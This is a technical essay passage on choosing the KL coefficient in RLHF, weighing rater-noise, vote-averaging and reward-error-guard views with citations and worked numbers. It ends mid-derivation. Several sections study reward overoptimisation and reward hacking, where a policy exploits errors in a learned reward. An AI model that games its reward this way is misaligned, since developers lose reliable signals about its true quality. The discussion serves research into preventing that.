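The experiments on combining two rewards come closer to testing the probabilistic idea. If raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness independently, given the prompt and the response, the sum of the two log probabilities is the log probability that a response is both helpful and harmless. Suppose one response beats its references 90% of the time on each property, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, but the first response is about 1.8 times as likely to succeed on both.

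Wang and colleagues compared this sum of transformed rewards with the best weighted sum of raw rewards. The transformed sum more often improved both properties together, even when the policy had barely changed and had little chance to exploit errors. The same was true in *best-of-k* sampling, which draws k responses and keeps the one with the highest combined reward, so the gain didn't depend on how well reinforcement learning worked.

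### How rater noise enters

For an ideal reward model, r = κu + c(x), so the probability of approval is σ(κ[u(y) − u(y_ref)]), which already includes the raters' rationality, κ.

When κ is close to 0, raters approve of every response about half the time, so approval carries almost no information and the policy stays close to π_ref. As κ grows, raters become nearly certain to approve of any response better than y_ref and to reject any worse one. The policy then drops the worse responses and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Matching with the raters' odds also keeps the policy at π_ref when κ = 0, but as κ grows it moves all the probability to the single best response.

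The table shows both rules with β = 1 for three responses that the reference policy gives equally often. Their utilities are one unit below, one unit above and two units above that of y_ref.

| κ | Approval: −1 | Approval: +1 | Approval: +2 | Odds: −1 | Odds: +1 | Odds: +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 34% | 35% | 28% | 34% | 38% |
| 1 | 14% | 39% | 47% | 4% | 26% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

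Conditioning on approval suits the geometry problem, where synthetic and coordinate solutions should both survive if both are good. It is less suited to a user who wants the best available answer, and it does less to correct the reference policy's mistakes. If π_ref is 10 times as likely to produce the worse of two answers, and perfectly reliable raters prefer both to y_ref, the approval policy is still 10 times as likely to produce the worse one.

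Conditioning on approval also acts like a KL coefficient that varies from response to response. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), so near a response that raters approve with probability p, the transformed reward rises 1 − p times as fast as the raw one. Training behaves locally as if it used the raw reward with β = 1/(1 − p), which is about 1 for a response that raters almost never approve, 2 for one as good as the reference and 100 for one that beats the reference 99% of the time.

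No single β can therefore replace κ. At κ = 1, conditioning on approval multiplies the odds of the best response in the table over the second best by 1.20. Doubling κ reduces this factor to 1.11, because more reliable raters approve of both responses almost every time. Halving β, which would have the same effect as doubling κ under the odds rule, raises it to 1.45. On this view, a developer who learns that the raters are noisier than expected should correct the reward inside the sigmoid and leave the KL coefficient unchanged.

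### The exponent that remains

Conditioning on G = 1 requires a KL coefficient of 1, but Wang and colleagues allow other values. They define their target as π_ref P(G = 1)^(1/γ), where γ is the KL coefficient β, and describe the exponent as a way to control the trade-off between reward and divergence. The coefficients in their appendix correspond to exponents between about 3.5 and 70 for the transformed reward, so they never trained the policy that plain conditioning gives, which has an exponent of 1.

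One reason may be that the conditioned policy stays so close to the original. If raters were perfectly reliable and the reference response were at the 85th percentile, conditioning would keep 15% of the original probability and give a KL divergence of log(1/0.15), or about 1.9. Some of the policies Wang and colleagues compared had a divergence of around 14.

A whole-number exponent n corresponds to unanimous approval by n independent raters, because if each approves a response with probability p, all of them approve with probability p^n. Setting β = 1/n conditions on that unanimous approval, so β = 0.1 conditions on ten raters all preferring the response to y_ref. All ten approve 35% of the time if each approves with probability 90%, but only 0.6% of the time if each approves with probability 60%.

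Conditioning on approval gives a small β a better defence than the odds rule does, because under the odds rule a small β seems to count the same evidence many times. Here the developer is setting a standard for responses the model has yet to write, not reporting that ten raters approved of them, and may reasonably set a demanding one. But the exponent then depends on how good the answers need to be, and the raters' temperature doesn't determine it. This interpretation also requires the raters to judge independently. If all ten make the same mistake, the chance of unanimous approval is closer to p than to p^10, and an exponent of 10 overstates what their agreement shows.

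An exponent below 1 can't be interpreted as a number of approving raters, because it would represent a fraction of a rater. A developer who wants β above 1 therefore needs some other justification.

### Updating without a likelihood

Statisticians have developed a way to update a distribution with no likelihood at all, known as generalised Bayes. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, begin with a prior π over some unknown θ and a loss l(θ, x), which measures how badly θ fits the data x. They choose the new distribution ν that minimises

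w E_ν[l(θ, x)] + KL(ν ‖ π),

and the solution is proportional to π(θ) exp(−w l(θ, x)). Their main requirement is coherence, meaning that updating on two observations in turn must give the same result as updating on both at once. They prove that this forces the penalty to be the KL divergence.

If θ is the response, π the reference policy, l the negative reward and w = 1/β, this is the RLHF objective. So multiplying the reference policy by exp(r/β) can be a legitimate update even if exp(r/β) is not the probability of any event. Bissiri and colleagues allow for information that has no probability model, such as an expert's remark that θ is close to zero. A reward model's score could count as such information.

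In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) prove that a generalized Bayes update is ordinary Bayes only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends on the data alone. The likelihood must cover every possible observation, including unfavourable ones. Conditioning on approval meets this requirement because the probabilities of approval and rejection, σ(r − r_ref) and 1 − σ(r − r_ref), sum to 1 for every response. If a favourable verdict instead multiplied the prior by exp(r/β) and an unfavourable one by exp(−r/β), the two factors' sum would vary between responses, and the update would not be ordinary Bayes.

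When an update fails, McAlinn and Takanashi interpret the result as a decision posterior, which is a rule for choosing at random among actions, rather than a set of beliefs. A language model's policy is already such a rule, so the description fits well. But π_ref is then a default with a penalty for departing from it, rather than a prior belief, and nothing in the probability model fixes the learning rate w. They therefore want anyone who uses such an update to report w and how they chose it.

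### Do the statisticians' criteria give the raters' temperature?

Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to choose w without prescribing one. The first sets w so that the expected loss from one observation equals the expected loss from the prior, where the prior's loss for θ is the log of the ratio between the prior's highest density and its density at θ. For squared-error loss, a normal prior and data with noise variance v, this gives w = 1/(2v), the same weight that ordinary Bayes would use for normal noise. Noisier data get less weight, which looks promising for a rule about noisy raters.

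The same criterion fails in RLHF. There, the loss of a response is the gap between its reward and the highest reward, so w is a constant A, which depends only on π_ref, divided by the average gap. With a logit reward, each gap is κ times the corresponding gap in utility. Noisier raters have a lower κ, which makes the gaps smaller and w larger, so κ cancels from the product of w and r. Raters who choose almost at random would therefore move the policy as far as experts with the same utilities.

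Other criteria set the likelihood's weight by comparing the data with the model's predictions. *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model* (Holmes and Walker, 2017) raises the likelihood to a power w, chosen so that the expected gain in information from one observation equals the gain that would occur if the model were true. If the model is correct, w tends to 1 as data accumulate. In one example, a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance equals the mean, is applied to data with a mean of 3.33 and a variance of 14.44, and w is about 0.68. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) tests *Safe Bayes* on regression problems. This method learns the weight from how well successive posteriors predict the next observation. In a case where the model wrongly assumed constant noise, ordinary Bayes overfitted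 badly, while Safe Bayes chose a weight of about 0.4 and predicted well.

These methods estimate a parameter from repeated data, so they apply to a policy only by analogy. They also correct for a model that fits the data badly, whereas we need to account for noisy raters. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the model is correct however noisy they are, so the approval likelihood should have a weight of 1 at any temperature. A weight of 0.4 would mean β = 2.5, but the exponents in Wang and colleagues' experiments range from 3.5 to 70. Because these are above 1, a developer can't defend them as a correction for the kind of misfit that Grünwald and van Ommen studied.

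One criterion from Bissiri and colleagues does yield the raters' temperature. They observe that w is determined by a single Bayes factor, the amount by which some observation should shift the odds between two values of θ. If we decide that the odds between two responses should shift by the raters' choice odds, we get β = T for a reward in utility units and β = 1 for a logit reward, but only because we assumed the matching rule when we chose the Bayes factor. If we use the ratio of approval probabilities instead, a pair of responses that win 99% and 99.9% of the time requires a β of about 255 on the raw reward, and a pair that win 0.1% and 1% of the time requires about 1.

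## The case for averaging rater noise away

Under the matching rule, raters who choose y1 three times in four shift the policy's odds by a factor of three toward y1, whether developers collected 20 judgments or 2,000. Supporters of averaging think this confuses label noise, the randomness in a single judgment, with reward uncertainty, the doubt about the true value of the reward. Collecting more labels reduces only the reward uncertainty. Similarly, readings from an imprecise scale stay just as scattered however many are taken, but their average approaches the true weight. If rater noise is measurement error of this kind, enough judgments from even poor raters will show which response is better, and β should depend on the uncertainty that remains after all the labels are collected.

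### Counting votes

Suppose one of two responses is better and each rater identifies it with probability p. A vote for y1 is then p/(1 − p) times as likely if y1 is better as it is if y2 is better. By Bayes' rule, the vote multiplies the odds that y1 is better by p/(1 − p), and a vote for y2 divides them by the same factor. If k of N votes go to y1, the votes together multiply the odds by

[p/(1 − p)]^(2k − N).

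When y1 really is better, k averages Np, so the exponent averages N(2p − 1), which is the expected margin of victory.

With 20 votes at p = 0.75, the expected result is 15 to 5. The margin is 10, and the odds grow by a factor of 3^10 = 59,049. Training on a logit reward with β = 0.1 shifts the policy by exactly this amount. In general, the β that agrees with the vote count is

β = 1/[N(2p − 1)].

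Here, β = 0.1 is a fair summary of 20 judgments, although under the matching rule it seemed to apply the same preferences ten times. β = 1 corresponds to a margin of one, so a developer who chooses it treats the whole dataset as one net vote.

Noise still matters in this formula, but more labels can make up for it. With 20 votes, lowering p from 0.75 to 0.6 raises β from 0.1 to 0.25. As N grows, β falls towards zero for any p above one half. About 550 votes at p = 0.55 are equivalent to 20 at p = 0.75. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives a general bound, of the order of log(m/δ)/(2p − 1)², on the votes per item needed to label m items by majority vote with at most a probability δ of any mistake. Lowering accuracy from 75% to 55% divides 2p − 1 by five, so it multiplies the votes needed by 25.

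The derivation assumes that raters err independently, that we know their accuracy, and that they are equally accurate whichever response is better. It also assumes that the better response is the same for every rater. If it isn't, a vote for y2 may not be a mistake.

Even if all four assumptions hold, the vote count measures confidence that one response is better, even if only slightly better. Suppose raters split 51 to 49 between two synonyms. After 10,000 votes, the expected margin is 200 votes, and the odds that the first synonym is better grow about 3,000-fold. A policy that follows those odds will almost never use the second synonym.

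Researchers have tried the same arithmetic in image classification. Bayesian neural networks often predict better when the likelihood gets more weight than Bayes' rule allows, which is called the cold posterior effect. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) attributes this to how people build datasets. If they keep an image only when S labellers agree, the natural likelihood for its label is one labeller's likelihood raised to the power S, which amounts to a temperature of 1/S. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) tested this idea on CIFAR-10H, a set of images with counts of the labels people gave. Giving the likelihood extra weight removed the effect, but the best weight did not equal the number of labellers, and a much smaller weight could be enough. Having many labels may therefore justify a smaller β, but setting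 β from the vote count may give the wrong value.

### Which response is better, and how often raters choose it

The same votes can answer a different question, namely what the raters' choice odds are. A choice rate estimated from N votes has variance p(1 − p)/N, and near p the log odds change 1/[p(1 − p)] times as fast as the rate. The standard error of the estimated log odds is therefore

1/√(Np(1 − p)).

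At p = 0.75, the true log odds are 1.10, and the standard error is 0.52 with 20 votes and 0.05 with 2,000. In odds, a 95% interval around 3 to 1 runs from about 1.1 to 8.3 with 20 votes and from about 2.7 to 3.3 with 2,000.

More labels give a more precise estimate of the odds that a rater picks y1, but those odds stay at 3 to 1. The odds that y1 is better keep growing as votes are added, and 2,000 votes produce an expected margin of 1,000. Both calculations are correct. The matching rule uses the first odds, so if the model starts out equally likely to give either response, it gives y2 a quarter of the time however large the dataset is. The averaging rule uses the second and soon stops giving y2. The choice between the rules can't be settled statistically, because it depends on whether the quarter of votes that went to y2 were errors.

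### Do real labels average out?

Developers seldom collect 20 votes on one pair. MultiPref, a preference dataset with 227 annotators, has four annotations for each comparison, but *ResponseRank* (2025) randomly keeps only one of them for training, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". In practice, N has to be the number of judgments on similar pairs, which the reward model pools.

Pooling doesn't have to waste labels. According to *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, learning a classifier from majority votes takes about as many labels in total as learning it from single noisy labels on more items. But pooling leaves the formula for β without an obvious value for N, because nobody can say how many of 300,000 comparisons bear on a particular pair of answers.

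Several experiments suggest that reward models can learn despite a lot of random noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The paper's predicted scaling trend still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes additional samples. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on clean labels scored 84.3% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better response. Its accuracy fell gradually as random labels replaced real ones, to 53.2%, close to chance, when all the labels were random.

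A better model of the noise can replace some of the missing labels. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from sparse, non-negative factors with a probability distribution over each. They trained it on 40,000 comparisons and corrupted up to 40% of the labels. At 40% noise, it did about as well as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model at 10% to 20% noise.

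These results mostly concern ranking, and noise can shrink the gaps between rewards without changing their ranking. Suppose raters prefer y1 90% of the time and a software fault replaces half the labels with coin flips. The recorded rate falls to 70%, and the odds drop from 9 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. A developer who trains on this reward with β = 1 gets a policy that shifts much less toward y1, although the fault has nothing to do with the responses. The case for averaging is most convincing here because we know the added noise carries no information about anyone's preferences.

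A developer can also average before fitting the reward, by training on the majority verdict for each pair. If 19 raters judge each pair and each is right with probability p = 0.75, the majority is right 99.1% of the time, and an ideal reward model learns odds of about 111 to 1 instead of the 3 to 1 it would learn from single votes. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) predicts that a model trained on majority votes becomes less well calibrated as the number of labels per item grows, while a model trained on the individual labels stays calibrated. Majority labels already include the averaging, so a developer who uses them and also lowers β to reflect the number of raters counts the same votes twice.

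### Does uncertainty call for a larger β?

Even if β should follow the remaining reward uncertainty, Hahami and colleagues show that more uncertainty does not necessarily require a larger β. They give each response a probability distribution over rewards, such as the spread of scores from several reward models. They then look for the single number, which they call the effective reward, that should replace this distribution in the usual RLHF objective.

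Their first derivation uses the optimality variable O, with P(O = 1) = exp(r/β). When r is uncertain, the probability that O = 1 is the average of exp(r/β) over the possible rewards. Training multiplies π_ref by the exponential of the effective reward over β, so the effective reward must be β log E[exp(r/β)]. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of exp(r/β) is exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), which gives an effective reward of

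μ + σ²/(2β).

So Bayesian averaging favours uncertain responses. Because the exponential curves upwards, a chance of a very high reward adds more than an equal chance of a very low one takes away. With σ = 1, the bonus is 0.5 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the policy's odds of choosing the uncertain response over one with the same mean and no uncertainty by e^50.

Much of this bonus comes from using exp(r/β) as the likelihood. The probability that a rater prefers a response to a reference answer can't exceed 1, so uncertainty has a milder effect on it. If a response's logit reward is 2 above the reference, that probability is 88%, and uncertainty with σ = 1 lowers the average to 84%. For a response 2 below the reference, the same uncertainty raises the average from 12% to 16%.

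The second derivation is a robust one. An imaginary adversary replaces the believed distribution of rewards, p, with a worse one, Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the smallest value of E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) that the adversary can reach. For a normal distribution, the best attack lowers the mean by some amount d at a cost of βd²/(2σ²). The total, μ − d + βd²/(2σ²), is smallest at d = σ²/β, where it equals

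μ − σ²/(2β).

The correction is the same size as before but has the opposite sign. Bayesian averaging weights every possible reward by its probability and then conditions on success, so a response gets more credit if it might be superb. The robust derivation assumes that errors in the reward will tend to go against the developer, which makes a response that might be terrible look worse.

Suppose y2 has a reward of exactly 0 and raters chose y1 over it in three-quarters of their votes. The estimated reward of y1 is then 1.10, and its σ is the standard error from the previous example.

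| Votes | β | Estimated reward | Bayesian effective reward | Robust effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 2.43 | −0.23 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.09 |

With 2,000 votes the corrections almost vanish, as supporters of averaging would expect. With 20 votes and β = 0.1, the robust reward is negative, so training moves the policy away from a response that 15 of 20 raters preferred. That seems absurd, and it happens because the formula uses β as both the policy's KL coefficient and the adversary's. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity and say that they "need not coincide". If the adversary has its own coefficient ρ, the robust reward is μ − σ²/(2ρ). The developer can then set β to 0.1 and ρ to 1, which restores the value of 0.97.

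Raising β has a different effect from either correction. It shrinks every reward gap in the same proportion, including those established by thousands of votes. An uncertainty penalty acts on each response separately, so unlike a larger β, it can change which response has the higher reward. If every response has the same σ, both corrections cancel when we compare two responses, so the policy is the same as it would be with no uncertainty.

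Whether training should favour or penalise high-scoring rewards depends on whether raters will get a chance to correct mistakes. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, fit the reward with an extra term that depends on how well the best policy would score if that reward were true. The term favours high-scoring rewards when developers can collect new comparisons during training, and penalises them when the data are fixed. With new comparisons, an overrated response soon reaches raters, who mark it down. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes bonuses that overestimate uncertain rewards so that the policy tries uncertain responses. A developer who trains once on a fixed dataset never gets those corrections, which is a good reason to prefer the penalty.

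### Penalising uncertain rewards

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, used separate coefficients for the KL penalty and for a penalty on uncertainty, measured by disagreement among several reward models. They argue that the KL penalty is weak where developers need it most. Training sometimes samples a poor answer that is less probable under the new policy than under the original model. The logarithm of the new probability divided by the original one is then negative, so the KL term rewards that answer.

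Hahami and colleagues show that their robust formula covers the usual ways of combining several reward models. The formula approaches the average score when the adversary's coefficient, β, is very large and the lowest score when β is very small. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the average minus a multiple of the variance. They caution that estimating the variance from five reward models gives a relative error of about 71%. At small β, the normal formula can also fall below the lowest score from any model.

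*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared these ensembles with a single model that learns both a mean and a spread for each reward. The researchers measured a response's uncertainty, u, by how much its reward distribution overlaps those of other responses, and trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on the mean minus λu. GPT-4o-mini judged the policy's answers against GPT-4o's. This policy's best win rate was 54.7%, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward and between 47.0% and 50.3% for ensembles of five. Its performance peaked at step 960, later than with the ordinary reward (640) or the ensembles (896). The penalty needed tuning, because λ = 10 worked well but λ = 50 prevented the policy from learning a stable strategy.

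This success doesn't clearly support averaging, because u also responds to label noise. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, u rose until half were reversed, then fell. A penalty on u therefore discourages responses that raters disagree about, even when more labels wouldn't reduce the disagreement. Ensemble disagreement did not follow this pattern, which Sun and colleagues count as a failure. On the averaging view, a measure of reward uncertainty alone shouldn't follow it. But the ensembles also measured reward uncertainty badly, giving about the same uncertainty on ordinary chat as on unfamiliar legal, mathematical and foreign-language text.

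*RewardUQ* (2026) separates label noise, which it leaves in the Bradley–Terry model, from uncertainty about the reward r, which it expresses as confidence bounds. In one of the methods it compares, the bounds narrow as the reward model sees more comparisons with similar features, which is a workable version of counting votes across pairs. No method was consistently best, and larger models tended to be more overconfident. The study did not test the methods in reinforcement learning.

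Duan and colleagues did use their model to train a policy. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the trained policy and the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the original 31%, with ties in the rest. The comparison shows that training helped, but it doesn't isolate the effect of modelling uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that discounting rewards for both model uncertainty and annotator disagreement reduced cases of reward hacking by 93.6%, though in simple grid worlds, not language models.

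A direct test of the vote count's effect would find the best β for different numbers of labels. These experiments instead varied the reward model or the uncertainty penalty, so they are stronger evidence for a separate correction for uncertain rewards than for any particular β.

### The reply from the matching side

A defender of matching can accept the vote count for pairs that raters have judged many times and still object to a small β everywhere, because a single β assigns the same number of votes to every response, including those unlike anything the raters saw. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected responses that a policy produced during training and separated those containing a token that the reward model's training data did not support in that context. They used a stronger model in place of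 human judgment. The reward model agreed with the stronger model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses and on 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on.

For such responses, the reference policy may hold more information than the votes do. OPT-1.3B failed when Xiao and colleagues removed the reference policy, which suggests how much that information can matter. A supporter of averaging can answer that a penalty on uncertain rewards should handle unfamiliar responses, so β can stay small for the rest. But this requires uncertainty estimates that detect unfamiliar text, and the ensembles that Sun and colleagues tested did not.

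More votes also can't remove an error that all the raters share or a real difference in taste. If a quarter of users prefer the second answer, 2,000 votes will estimate that share precisely, but a policy that treats the minority's votes as noise will almost never give those users the answer they prefer.

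## The case for treating the coefficient as a guard against reward errors

A reward model is most reliable on responses like those that raters compared. As training moves the policy away from π_ref, it produces more responses unlike any that raters have judged, and a high score becomes weaker evidence of quality. On the engineering view, β exists to limit this movement. Developers try several values, test the resulting models and keep the one that works best. The best value depends on the reward model, the training algorithm and the length of the run, so there is no particular reason to expect it to equal the raters' temperature.

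Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave several purposes for the KL penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models. The penalty keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and it preserves variety, as an entropy bonus would. In their story-continuation tasks, it was also part of the task, because raters judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vividly descriptive and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. It would have been needed for this even if the raters had been perfectly consistent.

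### Choosing a distance instead of a coefficient

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from π_ref. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target divergence and let β vary. After each step t, their controller computes the relative error

e_t = (KL_t − KL_target)/KL_target,

limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and sets

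β_(t+1) = β_t(1 + 0.1 e_t).

β rises to pull the policy back when it has moved too far, and falls when it has not moved far enough. Each step changes β by at most 2%, so halving it takes at least 35 steps. The target KL divergence was 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). At 10 nats, a typical response from the new policy is about 22,000 times as probable as under π_ref.

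This method cancels the effect of the raters' rationality on the policy. With an ideal logit reward, the best policy is proportional to π_ref exp(κu/β), which depends on κ and β only through their ratio. A target divergence fixes that ratio. If the raters become half as rational, the controller halves β and the best policy stays the same, whereas the matching rule would keep β at 1 and let the policy move less. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled the reward to have a variance of 1, which cancels κ even when β is constant. A developer who wants noisy raters to have less influence would have to lower the target.

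A controller can also work poorly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) tested one with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in early RLHF. The reward began to drop partway through the run because the policy had drifted so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. PPO without the controller reached a higher reward but had a much larger KL divergence.

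In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes a return to small fixed coefficients or none. TRL, a popular training library, has deleted its adaptive KL controller. Some small projects still set a KL target, such as the 3 nats in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026).

### Coefficients in use

Several well-known projects have published their KL coefficients. They include an Anthropic assistant, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022); OpenAI's InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022); and Meta's chat models, in *Llama 2* (2023). Lambert gives the current setting in open-instruct, an open-source training codebase.

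For a pair of responses that raters split 3 to 1, the third column of the table shows the factor by which each coefficient would multiply the policy's odds of giving the preferred response over the other. This assumes a calibrated logit reward and training that reaches its optimum. The factor is 3^(1/β), which is 3 under the matching rule.

| Project | β | Implied shift in odds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
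| DPO (Rafailov and colleagues) | 0.1 | 59,049 to 1 | Implicit in the policy |
| open-instruct (Lambert) | 0.05 | About 3.5 billion to 1 | Depends on the task |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | 0.02 | About 7 × 10^23 to 1 | Reward-model score, shifted to a set average |
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B (*Llama 2*) | 0.01 | About 5 × 10^47 to 1 | Score rescaled to a standard spread |
| Llama 2, 34B and 70B (*Llama 2*) | 0.005 | About 3 × 10^95 to 1 | Score rescaled to a standard spread |
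| Anthropic's assistant (Bai and colleagues) | 0.001 | About 10^477 to 1 | Raw preference-model score |

The rewards are on different scales, so the coefficients are not strictly comparable. Even so, the larger shifts cannot plausibly reflect what the raters meant.

The developers chose these values without studying the raters. Ouyang and colleagues found that coefficients of 0 and 2 performed poorly and that values around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best. The coefficient in *Llama 2* depends on the size of the policy, not on how consistently people judge its answers. Bai and colleagues wrote that their penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The KL divergence in their runs was typically below 100, so the whole penalty came to less than 0.1 units of reward. On their scale, a gap of 0.1 corresponds to raters preferring the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time.

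The best coefficient can also depend on whether the optimiser is stable. *SuperHF* (2023) reports a sweep of ten KL coefficients with all other settings fixed. The average reward was −2.86 with no penalty, peaked at −1.85 with β = 0.2, and fell to −2.13 at β = 0.4. *SuperHF* attributes the poor results at low β to unstable training. The fixed settings came from an earlier search for the best RLHF run, and a different learning rate might have moved the peak.

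### Why real runs stop far short of the optimum

The implied shifts are so extreme because they describe a fully trained policy. Ziegler and colleagues measured how close a policy gets to the best achievable reward in a test where they knew the true reward. They estimated the best achievable reward at each KL divergence by drawing many continuations from π_ref and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training samples, their policy was still well short of that optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

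InstructGPT's training used 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts. That is roughly eight responses per prompt, too few to establish odds of 10^23 between two answers. Reinforcement learning also learns from responses that the current policy produces, so once y2 appears only once in a thousand samples, training has few chances to make it rarer. The Llama 2 team trained for 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

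We can also estimate how far Anthropic's policy could have moved from π_ref before the penalty stopped it. At the optimum, one more nat of divergence should raise the reward by exactly β units. Bai and colleagues found that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the reward gain equals that square root, so that a policy at 100 nats has gained 10 units. Another nat would still add about 0.05 units, 50 times the coefficient of 0.001. The gain per nat would fall to 0.001 only at 250,000 nats. The trend could not continue that far, but the calculation suggests that something other than the penalty kept the policy close to π_ref.

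The table is therefore poor evidence for either side. It doesn't show that Anthropic's policy counted each preference a thousand times, as a supporter of matching might argue, or that such overcounting is harmless, as a supporter of small coefficients might.

### When more reward makes the model worse

The main evidence that a policy needs a guard against reward errors comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of responses labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the policies' scores from the gold model.

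The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted

R = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score took longer to fall. More training data also helped.

The gold model labelled every pair without noise, always choosing the response with the higher score. These "raters" therefore had a temperature of zero, so the matching rule for a reward in utility units would have set β = T = 0, which means no penalty. Overoptimisation still occurred, which I think is the strongest evidence against using rater noise to decide how strong the guard should be.

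Gao and colleagues also explain why simple noise would not produce the fall. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed. When the proxy score rises by one unit, the expected true reward rises by

Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If noise makes up half the variance in the proxy reward, the developer gets half the improvement that the proxy predicts. With noise alone, optimizing the proxy harder never lowers the true reward. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in true reward in its experiments mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, a proxy might learn to reward length from data in which longer answers were better, then keep rewarding it after it stops helping.

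Gao and colleagues' test of the KL penalty itself was less encouraging. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, and it made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have done. They therefore set β to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments. They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and noted that PPO already discourages large changes from one step to the next.

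So a developer may need to limit how far the policy moves from the reference model, but may not need a KL coefficient to do it. KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of danger. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, and they point out that a small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

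*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods. It fitted the same formula to them, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* analyzes how far the policy should move from the reference model with a given amount of data. In its theoretical model, the useful KL budget grows with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a prompt, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. The achievable improvement grows as the square root of the budget. Noisy labels don't change this growth rate, but they reduce the improvement that the theory guarantees.

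To test the prediction, the researchers increased M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward reached with their smallest proxy followed √(log M) closely (R² = 0.992), although log M fitted almost as well (0.990). They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so the experiment doesn't show which β would produce the right budget in PPO.

### Pipelines without a penalty

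Lambert reports that the GLM-5 team removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Kimi K2 and K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. His own team tried a small penalty while developing TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets the KL coefficient β to 0.

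Many recent pipelines train on rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests. Lambert considers these much less prone to overoptimisation than learned reward models, which would explain why developers need less of a guard. But the matching rule also implies a weaker penalty here, because a checker that never makes a mistake is a rater with T = 0. The trend away from KL penalties therefore doesn't support one view over the other.

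The TMax result also suggests that a penalty can stabilise training for reasons unrelated to errors in the reward. Lambert says that in long tasks with many tool calls, the more serious problem is that the model drifts from the version that generated the training samples. Newer methods limit that drift directly.

### A penalty that depends on the reward's reliability

The engineering view allows a formula for the penalty. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives one from the correlation ρ between the learned reward and the true reward, measured on responses from π_ref.

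Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under π_ref. Call the learned reward P and the true reward U. We can then write

P = ρU + √(1 − ρ²) W,

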